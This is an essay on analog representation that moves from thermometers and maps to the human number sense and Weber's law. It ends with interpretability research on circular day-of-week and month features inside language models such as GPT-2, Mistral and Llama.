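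John Kulvicki explains analog representation through abstraction. We can ignore the exact height of a thermometer's column and consider only that it is between 70 and 80 mm, which corresponds to a temperature between 70 °C and 80 °C. Ranges of the vehicle correspond to ranges of the content. Numeral displays generally do this poorly, because "79" and "80" are not close in shape. Lee, Myers and Rabin reply with a map whose maker assigned 100 shades of red to 100 population densities one by one, with darker shades for denser populations. Ranges of shade correspond to ranges of density on this map too, but they deny that it is analog, because the rule assigning shades to densities does not use the order of the shades. They conclude that abstraction is a symptom of analog representation and not its source.

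Kulvicki's idea is still the most suggestive one for the question about determinables. A column at 74 mm is also between 70 and 80 mm, and at some height on the scale. If each of these properties represented its counterpart, a single column would represent 74 °C, the seventies, and having some temperature or other. This looks like the two-part reading applied to a thermometer, but the reading would be too easy to satisfy, since every thermometer would represent all three however people used it. It is more plausible where someone responds to the wider range. A person across the room who can see only that the column is somewhere in the seventies uses the range as a vehicle. It is much harder to think of anyone who uses the fact that the column has some height or other.

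### Parts of a reading

According to the parts principle, the parts of a representation represent parts of what the whole represents. For example, the part of a cat photograph that shows the ears represents the cat's ears. The principle is false of words, since the "w" in "Antwerp" does not represent part of the city. It is also false of some analog representations, although the psychologist Susan Carey used the example of line length to argue that it holds for analog magnitude representations.

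Maley explains the difference with two kinds of magnitude. Extensive magnitudes, such as length and mass, have parts that add up. For example, a 67 mm length consists of a 33 mm length and a 34 mm length. Intensive magnitudes, such as temperature and density, do not have such parts. A temperature of 20 °C does not consist of 15 °C and 5 °C, and no general way of combining two objects adds their temperatures. The parts principle holds when an extensive magnitude represents another extensive magnitude. If a piece of string has one inch for each day since your birthday, each inch represents a day. But if the temperature of a mug of coffee represents the same number of days, the temperature has no parts to represent individual days.

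A thermometer's column has parts, but the temperature it represents does not, so a 10 mm section of a 70 mm column cannot represent part of the temperature. Maley finds other roles for the 10 mm. A column only 10 mm tall would represent 10 °C, and adding 10 mm to the present column would represent a rise of 10 °C. The reverse case occurs in the nervous system, where a firing rate may represent a weight. The weight has parts, but as Christopher Peacocke observed, a rate of 50 times per second does not have a rate of 17 times per second as a part.

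Maley does not think much depends on the parts principle, partly because some magnitudes do not fit neatly into either of the two kinds. Voltages, for example, add up in a series circuit but not in a parallel one. He thinks it matters more whether smaller amounts have an interpretation. The thermometer is a useful warning about activation vectors. A vector for 1975 is also the sum of other vectors, in indefinitely many ways, but we cannot infer that those vectors represent parts of 1975, or even that they represent anything when they occur in that sum.

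### Maps and thermometers

Maps are usually the main example of structural representation, in which relations within or between vehicles correspond to relations between the things they represent. Nicholas Shea counts maps as structural representations but excludes liquid thermometers. In *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation*, Maley argues that structural and analog representation are the same thing, and that maps differ from thermometers only in having more dimensions.

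Maley's argument depends on what a reading varies with. The height of a thermometer's column varies over time, as the temperature does. The grey level in a photograph varies from place to place, as the brightness of the scene does. A photograph therefore preserves both the order from dark to light and the horizontal and vertical arrangement of points. Thermometers placed all over a country and read at the same moment would similarly give us a heat map. *Structural and Analog Representation*, Maley's short statement of the thesis, adds that a photograph stays analog even if it has only 16 grey levels. One of his examples from the brain is the primary visual cortex, where neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field.

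Lee, Myers and Rabin deny that thermometers are structural representations because they think structural representation requires that the relations serve as inputs to further processing, and people do not normally read a thermometer by comparing pairs of heights. Marco Facchin, in a related objection, distinguishes four kinds of structural representation, including maps, which are single vehicles, and spaces, which are ranges of vehicles such as the heights of a column. Maley replies that it would be strange to count one thermometer as many vehicles and a heat map of many thermometers as one.

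Facchin's distinction matters for feature manifolds. All the points of a photograph exist together, so a viewer can compare any two of them. A thermometer's column has only one height at a time, and an activation vector likewise lies at only one place on a manifold. So even if maps and thermometers preserve order in the same way, a manifold may not represent a dimension as a map represents a region.

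Marc Artiga has argued that a system may make no use of a correspondence. The layout of the visual cortex, for instance, might result from saving energy as the brain develops, and later processing might not use it. Gregory Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro add that the same structure corresponds to many different things, so structure alone cannot determine what a system represents. Maley accepts both points. He assumes that something is a representation and claims only to say which kind it is. Thermometers represent temperature because of how people design and use them. For brains and large language models, he thinks one has to find out what causes a candidate state to change and how those changes affect later processing.

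Nirshberg and Shapiro also argue that simple detectors are just very coarse structural representations. They imagine a spring scale that moves in steps of one gram, then two grams, and so on, until it makes a single jump at 100 kg. Maley agrees about the scale, but not about every detector. A shop's conveyor belt may stop when a sensor finds that the nearest object is closer than a certain distance, or when an object interrupts a beam of light. The distance sensor could also control a lamp with ten levels of brightness for ten distances. The beam sensor can register only whether an object blocks the light. If each sensor only turns a lamp on or off, the lamps behave alike, and one has to look at the mechanism to tell that the distance sensor is a coarse representation and the beam sensor is a simple detector.

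### Does the scale represent temperature?

According to Maley, we can understand a single representation as analog only by considering how it would change if the quantity changed. A bar in a printed chart never moves, but it would have been taller if the figure had been higher. According to Lee, Myers and Rabin, it is primarily systems of representation that are analog, and one rule assigns many contents at once. A thermometer column at 21 mm represents 21 °C by a rule that also covers 20 mm and 22 mm. If the maker engraves the tube in Fahrenheit instead, the contents of all the readings change together.

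Numerals also depend on a general rule. We learn ten digits and what their places mean, rather than learning every numeral up to 100 separately. The rule for a thermometer column uses the order that the heights already have, whereas the meanings of the ten digits are conventional. So an analog device's dependence on a rule for the whole scale doesn't show that it represents a dimension, unless numeral displays represent one too.

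We can understand the statement that height represents temperature as shorthand for the rule that pairs each height with a temperature, even though one determinable seems to represent another here. There is also reason not to read more into it. A reading can be wrong, for example if the column is at 21 mm in a room at 25 °C. A badly engraved scale is faulty only because it makes the readings wrong, and there is no further fact about the room that the scale gets right or wrong.

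When a digital thermometer loses contact with its sensor, it may show two dashes followed by "°C", which indicates that the missing value is a temperature. The display therefore has a separate part for the dimension, which stays the same whatever the digits are, even when there are none. The column of liquid in an analog thermometer has no such part, although the maker may print "°C" on the glass beside it. In a network, a component shared by all the points on a manifold could play the same role as the printed "°C", but we couldn't tell from the order of the points whether there was one.

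For an ordinary thermometer, the scale fixes what the readings represent but does not itself represent temperature. The case that it does is stronger when a device uses the relations between readings. Suppose a controller stores yesterday's column height, subtracts it from today's, and turns on a heater if the column has fallen by more than 5 mm. It responds the same way to a fall from 30 °C to 20 °C as to one from 15 °C to 5 °C, and it would not work if the assignment of heights to temperatures were scrambled. The controller acts on the difference between the two heights, which represents a difference in temperature. But that content belongs to the pair of readings being subtracted, and the rest of the scale still matters only through the rule linking heights to temperatures.

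## The number sense: what an analog magnitude state represents

Humans and many other animals can judge roughly how many things they see or hear without counting them. Psychologists attribute this ability to an approximate number system, or number sense. Its states seem to be analog. No one decided what these states represent, as a thermometer's maker does for its readings, and philosophers disagree about which values they represent and even about whether they represent number.

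In a 2005 experiment by Hilary Barth and colleagues, preschool children saw dots on a screen. A cover then hid the dots, new ones appeared beside it, and the children had to say whether there were more hidden dots or visible ones. The displays contained up to 58 dots. Clarke and Beck point out in *Numbers, numerosities, and new directions* that people can hold only three or four seen objects in working memory, so the children could not have remembered each hidden dot and matched it to a visible one. They had to remember a summary of how many there were.

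Steven Franconeri and colleagues (2009) showed people 12, 24 or 48 circles. Lines connected none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the circles in pairs, so that each pair looked like a dumbbell. People judged that there were fewer circles when lines connected them, even though the experimenters had told them to ignore the lines. Clarke and Beck infer that the system counts whole objects by default, and that a dumbbell tends to count as one. Unlike weight, number depends on what we count as one thing. A group entering a restaurant may be one party, four couples and eight people, but its weight is the same however we divide it.

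### Weber's law

The accuracy of the number sense follows Weber's law, which also describes how well people judge length, duration, loudness and many other magnitudes. In its classic form, the law states that the smallest difference a person can reliably notice is a constant fraction of the starting value:

$$\frac{\Delta n}{n} = k.$$

If someone can just tell 12 dots from 10, then $k = 2/10 = 0.2$. The same person can just tell 24 dots from 20, but not 22 from 20.

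Beck (2023), in *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception*, warns that the word "just" hides a choice. Psychologists pick a success rate, such as 75 per cent, and call a difference noticeable if people detect it that often. Accuracy itself changes gradually. In a more technical form of the law, the standard deviation of people's judgments grows in proportion to the magnitude. If a display of $n$ dots produces an internal estimate with standard deviation $wn$, the chance of correctly picking the larger of two numbers is

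$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{n_2 - n_1}{w\sqrt{n_1^2 + n_2^2}}\right),$$

where $n_2$ is the larger number and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling both numbers leaves $P$ unchanged. With $w = 0.19$, a person is right about 75 per cent of the time for 10 against 12 and for 20 against 24, but only 64 per cent of the time for 20 against 22.

The formula predicts accuracy above 50 per cent for any two different numbers, however close they are. The psychologists Justin Halberda and Darko Odic, whom Beck quotes, remark that in theory even a baby would be above chance at seeing that 10,001 dots are more than 10,000. With the same $w$, the baby would be right about 50.015 per cent of the time, and an experimenter would need tens of millions of trials to distinguish that from chance.

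### Magnitudes without units

To ask what such a state represents, we need to separate the dimension from the value on it. Peacocke's *Magnitudes* (2014) distinguishes three levels. Distance is a magnitude-type, and the distance we measure as one metre is a magnitude of that type. When two rods are both a metre long, we may also want to distinguish their particular lengths, which Peacocke calls magnitude-tropes. In Johnson's terms, a magnitude-type is a determinable and its magnitudes are determinates. A trope belongs to a single object, so it is neither.

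Many magnitudes stand in ratios to one another, unlike determinates in general. A distance of 30 metres is three times a distance of 10 metres, but scarlet is not some number of times crimson. Peacocke calls magnitude-types with such ratios extensive, and number is one of them. He uses the word more broadly than Maley does. Density, for example, is extensive for Peacocke because densities have ratios, but Maley counts it as intensive.

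Peacocke is a realist about magnitudes, meaning he thinks they are part of the world and explain things in it. For example, a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow. The height has no unit until we choose one to measure it. We may describe it as 10 metres by comparing it with a standard metre rod in Paris, but the rod does not help explain the shadow, which would stay the same if someone filed the rod down. Other things that are 10 metres high are also irrelevant to the shadow.

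Perception of magnitudes lacks units too. We see how long the edge of a table is, but not in centimetres or inches. An expert may know at a glance that the edge is about 10 centimetres long, but Peacocke regards this as a further ability to identify a length that the expert sees the same way everyone else does. He had already described unit-free perception in "Analogue Content" (1986). The later paper gives a realist explanation, on which the length that causes the experience has no unit and perception represents that length as it is.

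Peacocke also gives a general form for the content of these experiences. We perceive an object as having a magnitude M, and M is "given as a magnitude of a certain kind", such as a height or a weight. A single experience therefore represents both the type (height) and the magnitude (this height). This account leaves open how the brain represents the type. Perhaps different neurons respond to heights and to weights, so that the type depends on which neurons are active and the magnitude on how active they are.

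Brad Thompson and David Chalmers deny that we perceive spatial magnitudes at all. If everything, including your body, doubled in size overnight, then thirty years later two metres might look to you just as one metre had looked before. The experience would then seem to represent only what the two cases have in common. Peacocke replies that the laws of nature rule this out, because signals in the doubled brain would have farther to travel and neurons would change in their proportions, so the brain would not work as it did before. The dispute raises the possibility that relations among experiences do not determine which magnitudes they represent. This particular puzzle does not arise for number, because ten dots would still be ten after everything doubled in size.

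### Analog contents and analog vehicles

In *The Primacy of Metaphysics* (2019), Peacocke added a test for analog content. As Beck explains it, perception has digital content if we can recognise the value by perception alone, and analog content otherwise. We can recognise three vertical strokes just by looking, but not 29, because we would not notice if there were 28 instead.

Beck objects that recognition comes in degrees. Seven strokes are harder to recognise than six and easier than eight, so whether they pass the test depends on how reliable we require people to be. He proposes to look instead at how recognition changes along the scale. One, two and three items are about equally easy to recognise, and Beck counts the content as digital there. Above three, recognition gets gradually worse, and he counts the content as analog. He also counts content as digital when recognition changes suddenly.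 For example, whether we hear /da/ or /ta/ depends on the delay between the movement of the tongue and the vibration of the vocal cords, and a small difference in delay is much easier to hear across the boundary between the two sounds than on one side of it.

These are claims about content, because they describe what a perceiver can tell apart. Beck makes a separate claim about vehicles, which he calls analog when they mirror what they represent. This is close to Maley's definition, in which more of one magnitude represents more of another. Lee, Myers and Rabin had objected that being analog concerns how vehicles represent contents and is not a property of vehicles. Beck answers that it is a relational property of vehicles, as weight is of bodies.

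He had developed the view in two earlier papers. The 2015 paper was an introduction to analog magnitude representations, the family that includes the states of the number sense, and argued that those states are representations in a different format from conceptual thought. The 2019 paper argued from Weber's law that perception is analog. The 2023 paper connects the two kinds of claim by arguing that the content of magnitude perception is analog at least partly because its vehicle is.

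### From Weber's law to the vehicle

Beck first supposes that neurons represent length by how often they fire. A 40-inch line usually makes them fire 40 times per second, but sometimes 39 or 41 times, and less often 38 or 42. People often confuse this line with a 39-inch line because the two produce almost the same spread of rates, but they rarely confuse it with a 20-inch line because those spreads hardly overlap.

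Suppose instead that the brain used binary digits, with 101000 for 40, and that noise sometimes flipped a digit. A single flip can turn 40 into 32 (100000), but turning 40 into 39 (100111) takes four. We would then expect people to confuse 40 with 32 more often than with 39, contrary to Weber's law. Beck concludes that an analog vehicle is the best explanation of the law.

The main objection is that a digital code could produce the same errors if its noise had the right pattern. Beck concedes this and says he never meant his argument as a proof. He replies that a digital code would need ad hoc assumptions about noise, whereas with an analog vehicle we would expect people to confuse similar magnitudes.

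The reply is good as far as the confusion of neighbours goes. But Weber's law also says how fast the confusion grows, and here the analog account needs an assumption about noise as well. As Beck notes, the noise must grow in proportion to the firing rate, or else it must be constant while the rate follows the logarithm of the magnitude. (The logarithms of 10 and 12 are as far apart as those of 20 and 24.)

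The objection also becomes harder to answer if the noise comes before the code. The brain might estimate a number by some noisy process and then record the estimate in perfectly reliable digits. Its judgments would still obey Weber's law. Beck could reply, plausibly, that an analog magnitude still best explains the earlier process. But the argument would then establish only that there is an analog stage somewhere between the dots and the answer. The state that later processes use might still be digital.

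A 1993 model by Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux shows how the format can change from one stage to the next. Ball describes its four layers in *On Representational Content and Format in Core Numerical Cognition*. The first registers the sizes and positions of objects, and the second separates position from size. The third ignores size and adds up the activity, so more objects produce more activity. Each unit in the fourth layer responds only when this total lies between a lower and an upper bound.

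The total in the third layer fits Maley's definition, but a single unit in the fourth does not. A unit that responds to about ten objects does not respond to five or twenty. If units for larger numbers respond to wider ranges, judgments that rely on the fourth layer can still follow Weber's law. So we can't tell from the law whether one quantity represents number by its amount or many units each cover part of the range. A similar widening occurs in a language model that counts characters.

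### Ten dots

When someone glances at ten dots, the resulting state may represent *exactly ten*, with all the imprecision in the vehicle. Peacocke holds a similar view about length, that we perceive precise lengths but cannot reliably recognise them again. Clarke and Beck point out that even a continuous vehicle can represent discrete contents. For example, every firing rate from 9.5 to 10.5 might represent ten.

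On this account, the number sense is usually wrong. With $w = 0.19$, the estimates for ten dots have a standard deviation of 1.9, and only about one in five rounds to ten. Such frequent error may be acceptable, since a thermometer that is usually off by a degree still represents exact temperatures. But nobody built the number sense to represent exact numbers, and its pattern of errors gives us little reason to say that it does. In his commentary on Clarke and Beck, Peacocke himself instead gives the content in the number case as "roughly that many", and he calls the state unspecific because it does not refer to one particular number.

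The content may instead be a range, such as eight to twelve. Beck develops this idea with Peacocke's notion of a scenario, a way of filling out the space around the perceiver. When you take off your glasses, your experience is compatible with more scenarios, so Peacocke suggested that its content is, strictly speaking, a set of scenarios. Similarly, the content for seven strokes might be a set of scenes with five to nine strokes, and for 27 strokes a set with perhaps 20 to 34. The experience is accurate if any scene in the set matches the world. The range widens as the number grows, so the content itself reflects Weber's law.

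A related proposal is that the state represents *a probability distribution* that peaks at ten and would be flatter for larger numbers. Unlike a range, which would include ten and twelve equally, the distribution gives ten a higher probability than twelve. Beck mentions this alternative, though he doubts that perceptual experience assigns probabilities.

Clarke and Beck argue that neither a range nor a distribution can account for all the imprecision. If ten dots always produced a state representing eight to twelve, people could reliably answer "ten" by reporting the midpoint, but they cannot. Some of the imprecision must therefore lie outside the content. The obvious way to combine imprecise content with noise in the vehicle is to let the noise shift the range, so that ten dots produce the range eight to twelve on one occasion and seven to eleven on another.

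The content could also be the single property of being *about ten* in number. Ball treats "approximately sixteen" as a quantifier, like "at least two" or "exactly three". It applies to the dots on a screen if there are approximately sixteen of them, and fifteen would presumably count. When the commentator Ian Lyons suggested contents such as "13ish", Clarke and Beck replied that they did not know what this could mean other than a range or a distribution.

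Johnson's distinction suggests that "about ten" is a determinable at an intermediate level, since it is less specific than "exactly ten", much as red is less specific than scarlet. It groups numbers because they are close together, whereas a set could contain 3, 10 and 41. It may also have borderline cases, which a range with sharp ends does not. But "about ten" is still a value on the scale of number, so a state with this content would be unspecific without representing number as such.

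### Which dimension?

All of these proposals assume that the dimension is number. Critics have argued that the system instead responds to the total area of the dots, their density or some other quantity that tends to rise with number. Clarke and Beck (2021) reject these arguments in *The number sense represents (rational) numbers*, partly because people who judge arrays of dots are more sensitive to number than to area or density. Several commentators replied that this result changes when experimenters use perceived area instead of true area, and Clarke and Beck acknowledge that the interpretation of those studies is disputed. The dumbbells are probably better evidence, because connecting two circles makes them count as one thing, which changes the number of things but not the area of the circles.

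Clarke and Beck propose that the system represents natural numbers such as 7 and other rational numbers such as 3.5, but not irrational numbers such as √2. Their evidence includes experiments in which people used the number sense to gamble on the more favourable of two ratios.

Peacocke and Ball both object that a ratio is not a number. Someone may appreciate that 6:4, 12:8 and 3:2 are the same ratio without representing it as the single number 1.5. Ball argues in *Sizes, Ratios, Approximations* that the difference shows up in addition, since we can add ½ and ¼ but the ratios 1:2 and 1:4 have no sum. An experimenter could therefore test whether the number sense can add such values. Clarke and Beck welcomed the test and said they knew of no existing evidence.

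Tyler Burge had proposed in 2010 that the system represents *pure magnitudes*. A pure magnitude is a size considered apart from whether it is the size of a length, a duration, a weight or a collection. The idea comes from the ancient Greek theory of proportion, which could compare ratios without using real numbers. Peacocke gives a modern version by the logician Dana Scott. The ratio of $x$ to $y$ is the same as that of $z$ to $w$ if, for all whole numbers $m$ and $n$,

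$$mx < ny \quad\text{exactly when}\quad mz < nw.$$

For example, taking $m = 13$ and $n = 8$ shows that 4:7 and 5:8 are different ratios. Thirteen fours are 52, which is less than eight sevens (56), but thirteen fives are 65, which is more than eight eights (64). The definition compares lengths only with lengths and durations only with durations, but we can still use it to show that one metre is to 50 centimetres as 30 seconds is to 15 seconds.

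Gross, Kowalsky and Burge (2021), in *Representation of pure magnitudes in ANS*, defend Burge's proposal as the simpler one. As Clarke and Beck report the argument, the number sense cannot count, match items one to one or find the number after a given one, so we need not credit it with the full structure of the natural numbers. Gross and colleagues also think perception already uses pure magnitudes for length and weight, which would explain why we perceive these without units.

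Clarke and Beck reply that pure magnitudes have too much structure. The Greeks introduced them for ratios that we now express with irrational numbers, and there is no evidence that the number sense distinguishes such ratios. Clarke and Beck answer the point about units with Peacocke's explanation that length itself has no unit. They also argue that the number sense depends on how we divide a scene into objects, whereas pure magnitudes in general do not.

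Gross and colleagues answer the last point by saying that perception represents various types of magnitude in terms of pure magnitudes. One of these types is membership of a collection, which does depend on how we divide the scene. Clarke and Beck say that a discrete pure magnitude that measures membership is a natural number. If they are right, this part of the dispute is mostly about words, but not entirely, because Gross and colleagues split the content into a type and a size, and the same size could occur with another type.

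Brown, in *Positing numerosities may be metaphysically extravagant; positing representation of numerosities is not*, questions Clarke and Beck's assumption that we should prefer contents that science already recognises, such as numbers. Without that assumption, he argues, many other contents fit the evidence. Clarke and Beck allow exceptions, as with young children, who confuse heat with temperature so systematically that neither alone is the right content for them. But all mental representation is noisy, and Clarke and Beck fear that inventing a new content for every imperfection would obscure real connections between mind and world. Preferring recognised contents is a reasonable policy for choosing the dimension, but it helps less with the value, because "exactly ten", "eight to twelve" and "about ten" are all scientifically respectable.

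### Experiments that could separate the accounts

Discrimination tests alone will not settle what the number sense represents when someone sees ten dots, because noise in the vehicle and imprecision in the content can lead to the same errors. Varying the precision of the state while keeping the number fixed would help, for example by showing ten dots either clearly or in a brief, blurred display. If people rely less on the number sense after the blurred display, the system has information about its own precision. The content could carry that information as the width of a range or distribution. If the content were exactly ten in both cases, the information would have to come from elsewhere, such as the visible blur.

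Bets could distinguish a distribution from a range. Someone whose state contains a distribution that peaks at ten should accept worse odds on ten than on twelve, while someone with only the range eight to twelve should treat them alike. A range is harder to distinguish from "about ten", because although the range has sharp ends on each occasion, noise would move those ends between occasions and make the average results smooth. We would need tests of arithmetic to decide between natural numbers, rational numbers and pure magnitudes. Evidence that the system adds ½ and ¼ would favour rational numbers over mere ratios, and Clarke and Beck say that evidence that it calculates square roots might show that it represents irrational numbers after all.

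None of these experiments would show whether the system represents number as a dimension. Cases in which the brain combines different types of magnitude are the most useful for that. There is evidence that animals compute a rate by dividing the number of events by the time the events take. Ten events in five seconds is a rate of two per second, while five events in ten seconds is 0.5 per second, so the process must not confuse the number with the duration.

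Two arrangements would prevent the brain from confusing numbers with durations. Separate groups of neurons might handle number and duration, each with its own connection to the process that performs division. The connections would then determine what each value is a value of, just as a thermometer's construction determines that its readings are of temperature, and no state would need to represent number in general. Or the brain might use a common code for sizes and add a separate signal for the type of quantity, which would support the two-part reading. Damage to that signal should leave the sizes intact but make the system mix up numbers and durations.

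Clarke and Beck cite a 2018 study by Odic in which children's precision for number developed differently from their precision for continuous magnitudes. This is some evidence against a common code, though the difference could also arise if a common code received inputs from systems that mature at different rates.

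## The circle of weekdays in language models

It is hard to tell whether the brain has one signal for a size and another that marks it as a number or a duration. The same kind of question is easier to study in a language model, because researchers can record every activation and change it during a run. The days of the week have become a standard test case because there are only seven, their order is undisputed, and a model needs them to answer simple questions about dates.

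### One feature or seven

A network that distinguishes the days might have seven features, one for each day, or a single feature with seven values. Engels and colleagues try to separate these possibilities by defining a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to some of the possible inputs. The feature is active on those inputs and inactive on all others. For example, the function that maps each whole-number token to its value is a one-dimensional feature, active only on those tokens. A day-of-the-week feature would be active on inputs that concern a day, and might assign each of them a point in a plane.

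We can always turn two unrelated features into one by listing their numbers together. To exclude such combinations, Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift divides its coordinates into two groups, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of two conditions. The feature is *separable* if the groups are statistically independent:

$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b).$$

They suggest the latitude and longitude of places as an example. The two numbers come together, but they treat them as independent. The feature is a *mixture* if $b$ stays at zero for some share $w$ of the inputs, and these inputs form a separate group from the rest:

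$$p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b),$$

where $\delta(b)$ puts all the probability at $b=0$, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ describe the two groups. Breeds of dog would form a mixture if each breed had its own perpendicular direction, since an input about a poodle would have a zero for every other breed.

If the seven weekdays had seven perpendicular directions, they would also form a mixture, and we would have little reason to call them one feature. A continuous circle is not separable, because its coordinates are not independent: a point's horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical positions. It is also not a mixture, because no straight line contains more than a tiny share of its points.

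Seven tight clusters at the corners of a heptagon are a harder case. A line through any two corners contains two of the seven days, so if the days are equally common, the heptagon counts as a mixture under the strict definition, with $w = 2/7$. Engels and colleagues avoid this result by replacing the strict conditions with two scores: the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates under any rotation, and the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band. They accept that this makes irreducibility a matter of degree, and perhaps subjective.

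The claim that the seven days form one feature is therefore about how the vectors are distributed over ordinary text. It concerns the vehicle and doesn't settle the content. Engels and colleagues also considered a definition based on interventions, which depends on whether one can split a representation without changing the model's answers on a task. They did not adopt it as their main definition because it requires choosing a task in advance, and they wanted to search for features without one.

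### Finding the circle

The search uses sparse autoencoders. If an autoencoder had only two latents for the plane of the circle, it would need both for almost every day, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Training therefore tends to produce a larger group of latents that point in various directions within the plane. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the resulting shapes.

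In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the researchers divided about 25,000 latents into 1,000 clusters. One cluster produced the days of the week in order around a circle, and two others did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, a larger open model, 65,536 latents gave roughly 2,700 clusters, including circles for days and months. The researchers chose these examples by eye after looking at about 500 clusters in the first model and 2,000 in the second. The clusters' scores provide some independent support, since in GPT-2 the days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. But the researchers do not know whether they missed interpretations of the other high-scoring clusters.

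In Mistral, "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday on the circle of weekdays, and "winter" lies between December and January on the circle of months. Both are less specific than the days and months around them, since a winter day may fall in any of several months. Yet each occupies one region of its circle, much as a single month does. The angle alone therefore does not show whether an activation represents winter or the turn of the year.

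The circles also have a third dimension. The direction in which the rebuilt activations vary most usually corresponds to overall intensity, and the circle's radius grows as intensity increases. Engels and colleagues suggest that the whole structure is best thought of as a cone.

### Calendar arithmetic

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Combining seven days with seven intervals gave 49 weekday prompts, and combining twelve months with twelve intervals gave 144 month prompts.

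| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Random guessing would get about 7 of the weekday prompts and 12 of the month prompts right, so GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the task. The scores also depend on the model version and the prompt wording. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a rerun with slightly different prompts, in which a Llama model got 86 per cent of the weekday questions right, a Mistral model 59 per cent and a Qwen model 77 per cent.

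In the original experiment, 13 of Mistral's 18 wrong weekday answers were the day just before the right one, and 17 of its 19 wrong month answers were the month before. Errors that mostly fall one step short look more like mistakes in counting the interval than noise in an analog state. Such noise would also make the model confuse neighbouring days or months, as people confuse similar numbers of dots, but it should lead to errors in both directions.

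The main experiment changed the day inside the model. Engels and colleagues took the activations at the token for the day and reduced them to their five principal components. Within these, they fitted a linear map to the points

$$\text{circle}(\alpha) = \left[\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right],$$

where $\alpha$ numbers the days from 0 to 6. In a prompt about Monday, they could then replace the point for Monday with the point for, say, Thursday. They also replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts, in case the model had a second copy of the day elsewhere. With six replacement days for each weekday prompt and eleven replacement months for each month prompt, this came to 294 interventions on weekdays and 1,584 on months.

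They measured success by the model's logits, the scores it converts into next-token probabilities. In early layers, moving the point on the circle shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the new day. Moving the point usually worked better than replacing all five components. The effect faded at around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt. The researchers also tried points inside and outside the circle, and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle.

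Intervening on the circle that the autoencoder had found in ordinary text also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, interventions in its plane left the new answer's logit 2.01 above the original answer's on average, compared with 2.58 for the circle fitted to the prompts. The autoencoder's circle carried over better to other layers. At layer 6, interventions in the same plane still left the new answer's logit 2.32 higher, while the layer 8 circle fitted to the prompts had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the plane is part of the model, since an artefact of 49 similar sentences would be unlikely to have these effects.

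### Distance along a curve

The interventions show that the angle matters, but they don't explain why Tuesday lies closer to Wednesday than to Friday. Modell and colleagues propose a theory of such distances. They define a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between any two. For dates, the distance might be the number of days between them, counted the shorter way round the year.

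The theory has two assumptions. The first is that values and directions in activation space correspond one to one and continuously, so that nearby values have nearby directions. The second is that, for nearby values $z$ and $z'$, cosine similarity depends only on their distance and falls as the distance grows:

$$\text{CosSim}\big(\phi(z), \phi(z')\big) = g\big(d(z,z')^2\big).$$

Here $\phi(z)$ is the unit vector for the value $z$. The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. Since $g(0)=1$, this is roughly $-2g'(0)\,d(z,z')^2$ for a small step, so the length of the step is

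$$\|\phi(z) - \phi(z')\| \approx \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\; d(z,z').$$

The factor under the root is the same everywhere on the curve. Adding up many small steps therefore gives a length along the curve that is proportional to the distance between the values at its ends. The straight-line distance between two distant points may not reflect the distance between their values, because the curve can bend back towards itself.

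Bends in the loop can also be useful. A later layer can easily compute a weighted sum of a point's coordinates. On a flat circle, any such sum rises and falls only once over the week. If the loop also bends through other dimensions, a weighted sum can pick out more complicated patterns, such as Monday, Wednesday and Friday together.

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on dates of the year in a text-embedding model from OpenAI. Distances along the curve correlated at 0.97 with distances in the calendar. For years in GPT-2 small, distances along the curve did not match the ordinary differences between years, because recent years were too far apart on the curve. When the researchers instead measured each year by the logarithm of how long it fell before 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation was 0.99.

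The logarithmic scale is plausible, since people write more about the recent past. But the researchers chose it after the first measure had failed, and some measure will always fit, because we could define the distance between two years as the length of the curve between them. The finding that a curve encodes distance is therefore informative only to the extent that we have a reason to accept the measure other than its fit.

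The theory is also less informative about weekdays than about dates. Its result applies to continuous paths, and a set of seven separate days contains none. Modell and colleagues note that the image of a set of $m$ separate values is just $m$ points. Their theory therefore yields a loop for the week only if the underlying values are moments in a continuous week rather than seven separate days.

### Steering along the curve and across it

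Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared distances inside a model with distances between its answers. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and recorded the activations at layer 28. After reducing these to 64 principal components, they averaged the activations for questions with the same correct answer to get a centroid for each day. They then drew a smooth closed curve through the seven centroids.

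Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve, in the same way, to the model's outputs. For each question, the model assigns a probability to every day, with most of it on one day and much of the remainder on that day's neighbours. Before fitting the curve, they averaged these distributions over questions with the same correct answer and took the square root of every probability, which let them measure the difference between two distributions as an ordinary distance. The days form a loop in the outputs too, in the same order.

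The distances between pairs of weekdays along the first curve had a correlation of 0.99 with the distances along the second. For months, the correlation was 0.89. Using straight lines between the activations instead lowered the correlation to 0.89 for weekdays and 0.53 for months.

The correlation of 0.99 for weekdays is less impressive than it looks, because it mainly reflects the even spacing of the days along both curves. The researchers knew the order of the days and drew both curves in that order. Even if all seven centroids had been equally far from one another, with no circle at all, a curve through them in calendar order would still put Thursday about three times as far from Monday as Tuesday is.

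If the seven days were evenly spaced on a flat circle, the straight-line distances between them would correlate at about 0.99 with distances around the circumference. The measured correlation at layer 28 was only 0.89, so the days there cannot form such a circle. This agrees with the earlier finding by Modell and colleagues that the ring also varies in a third dimension.

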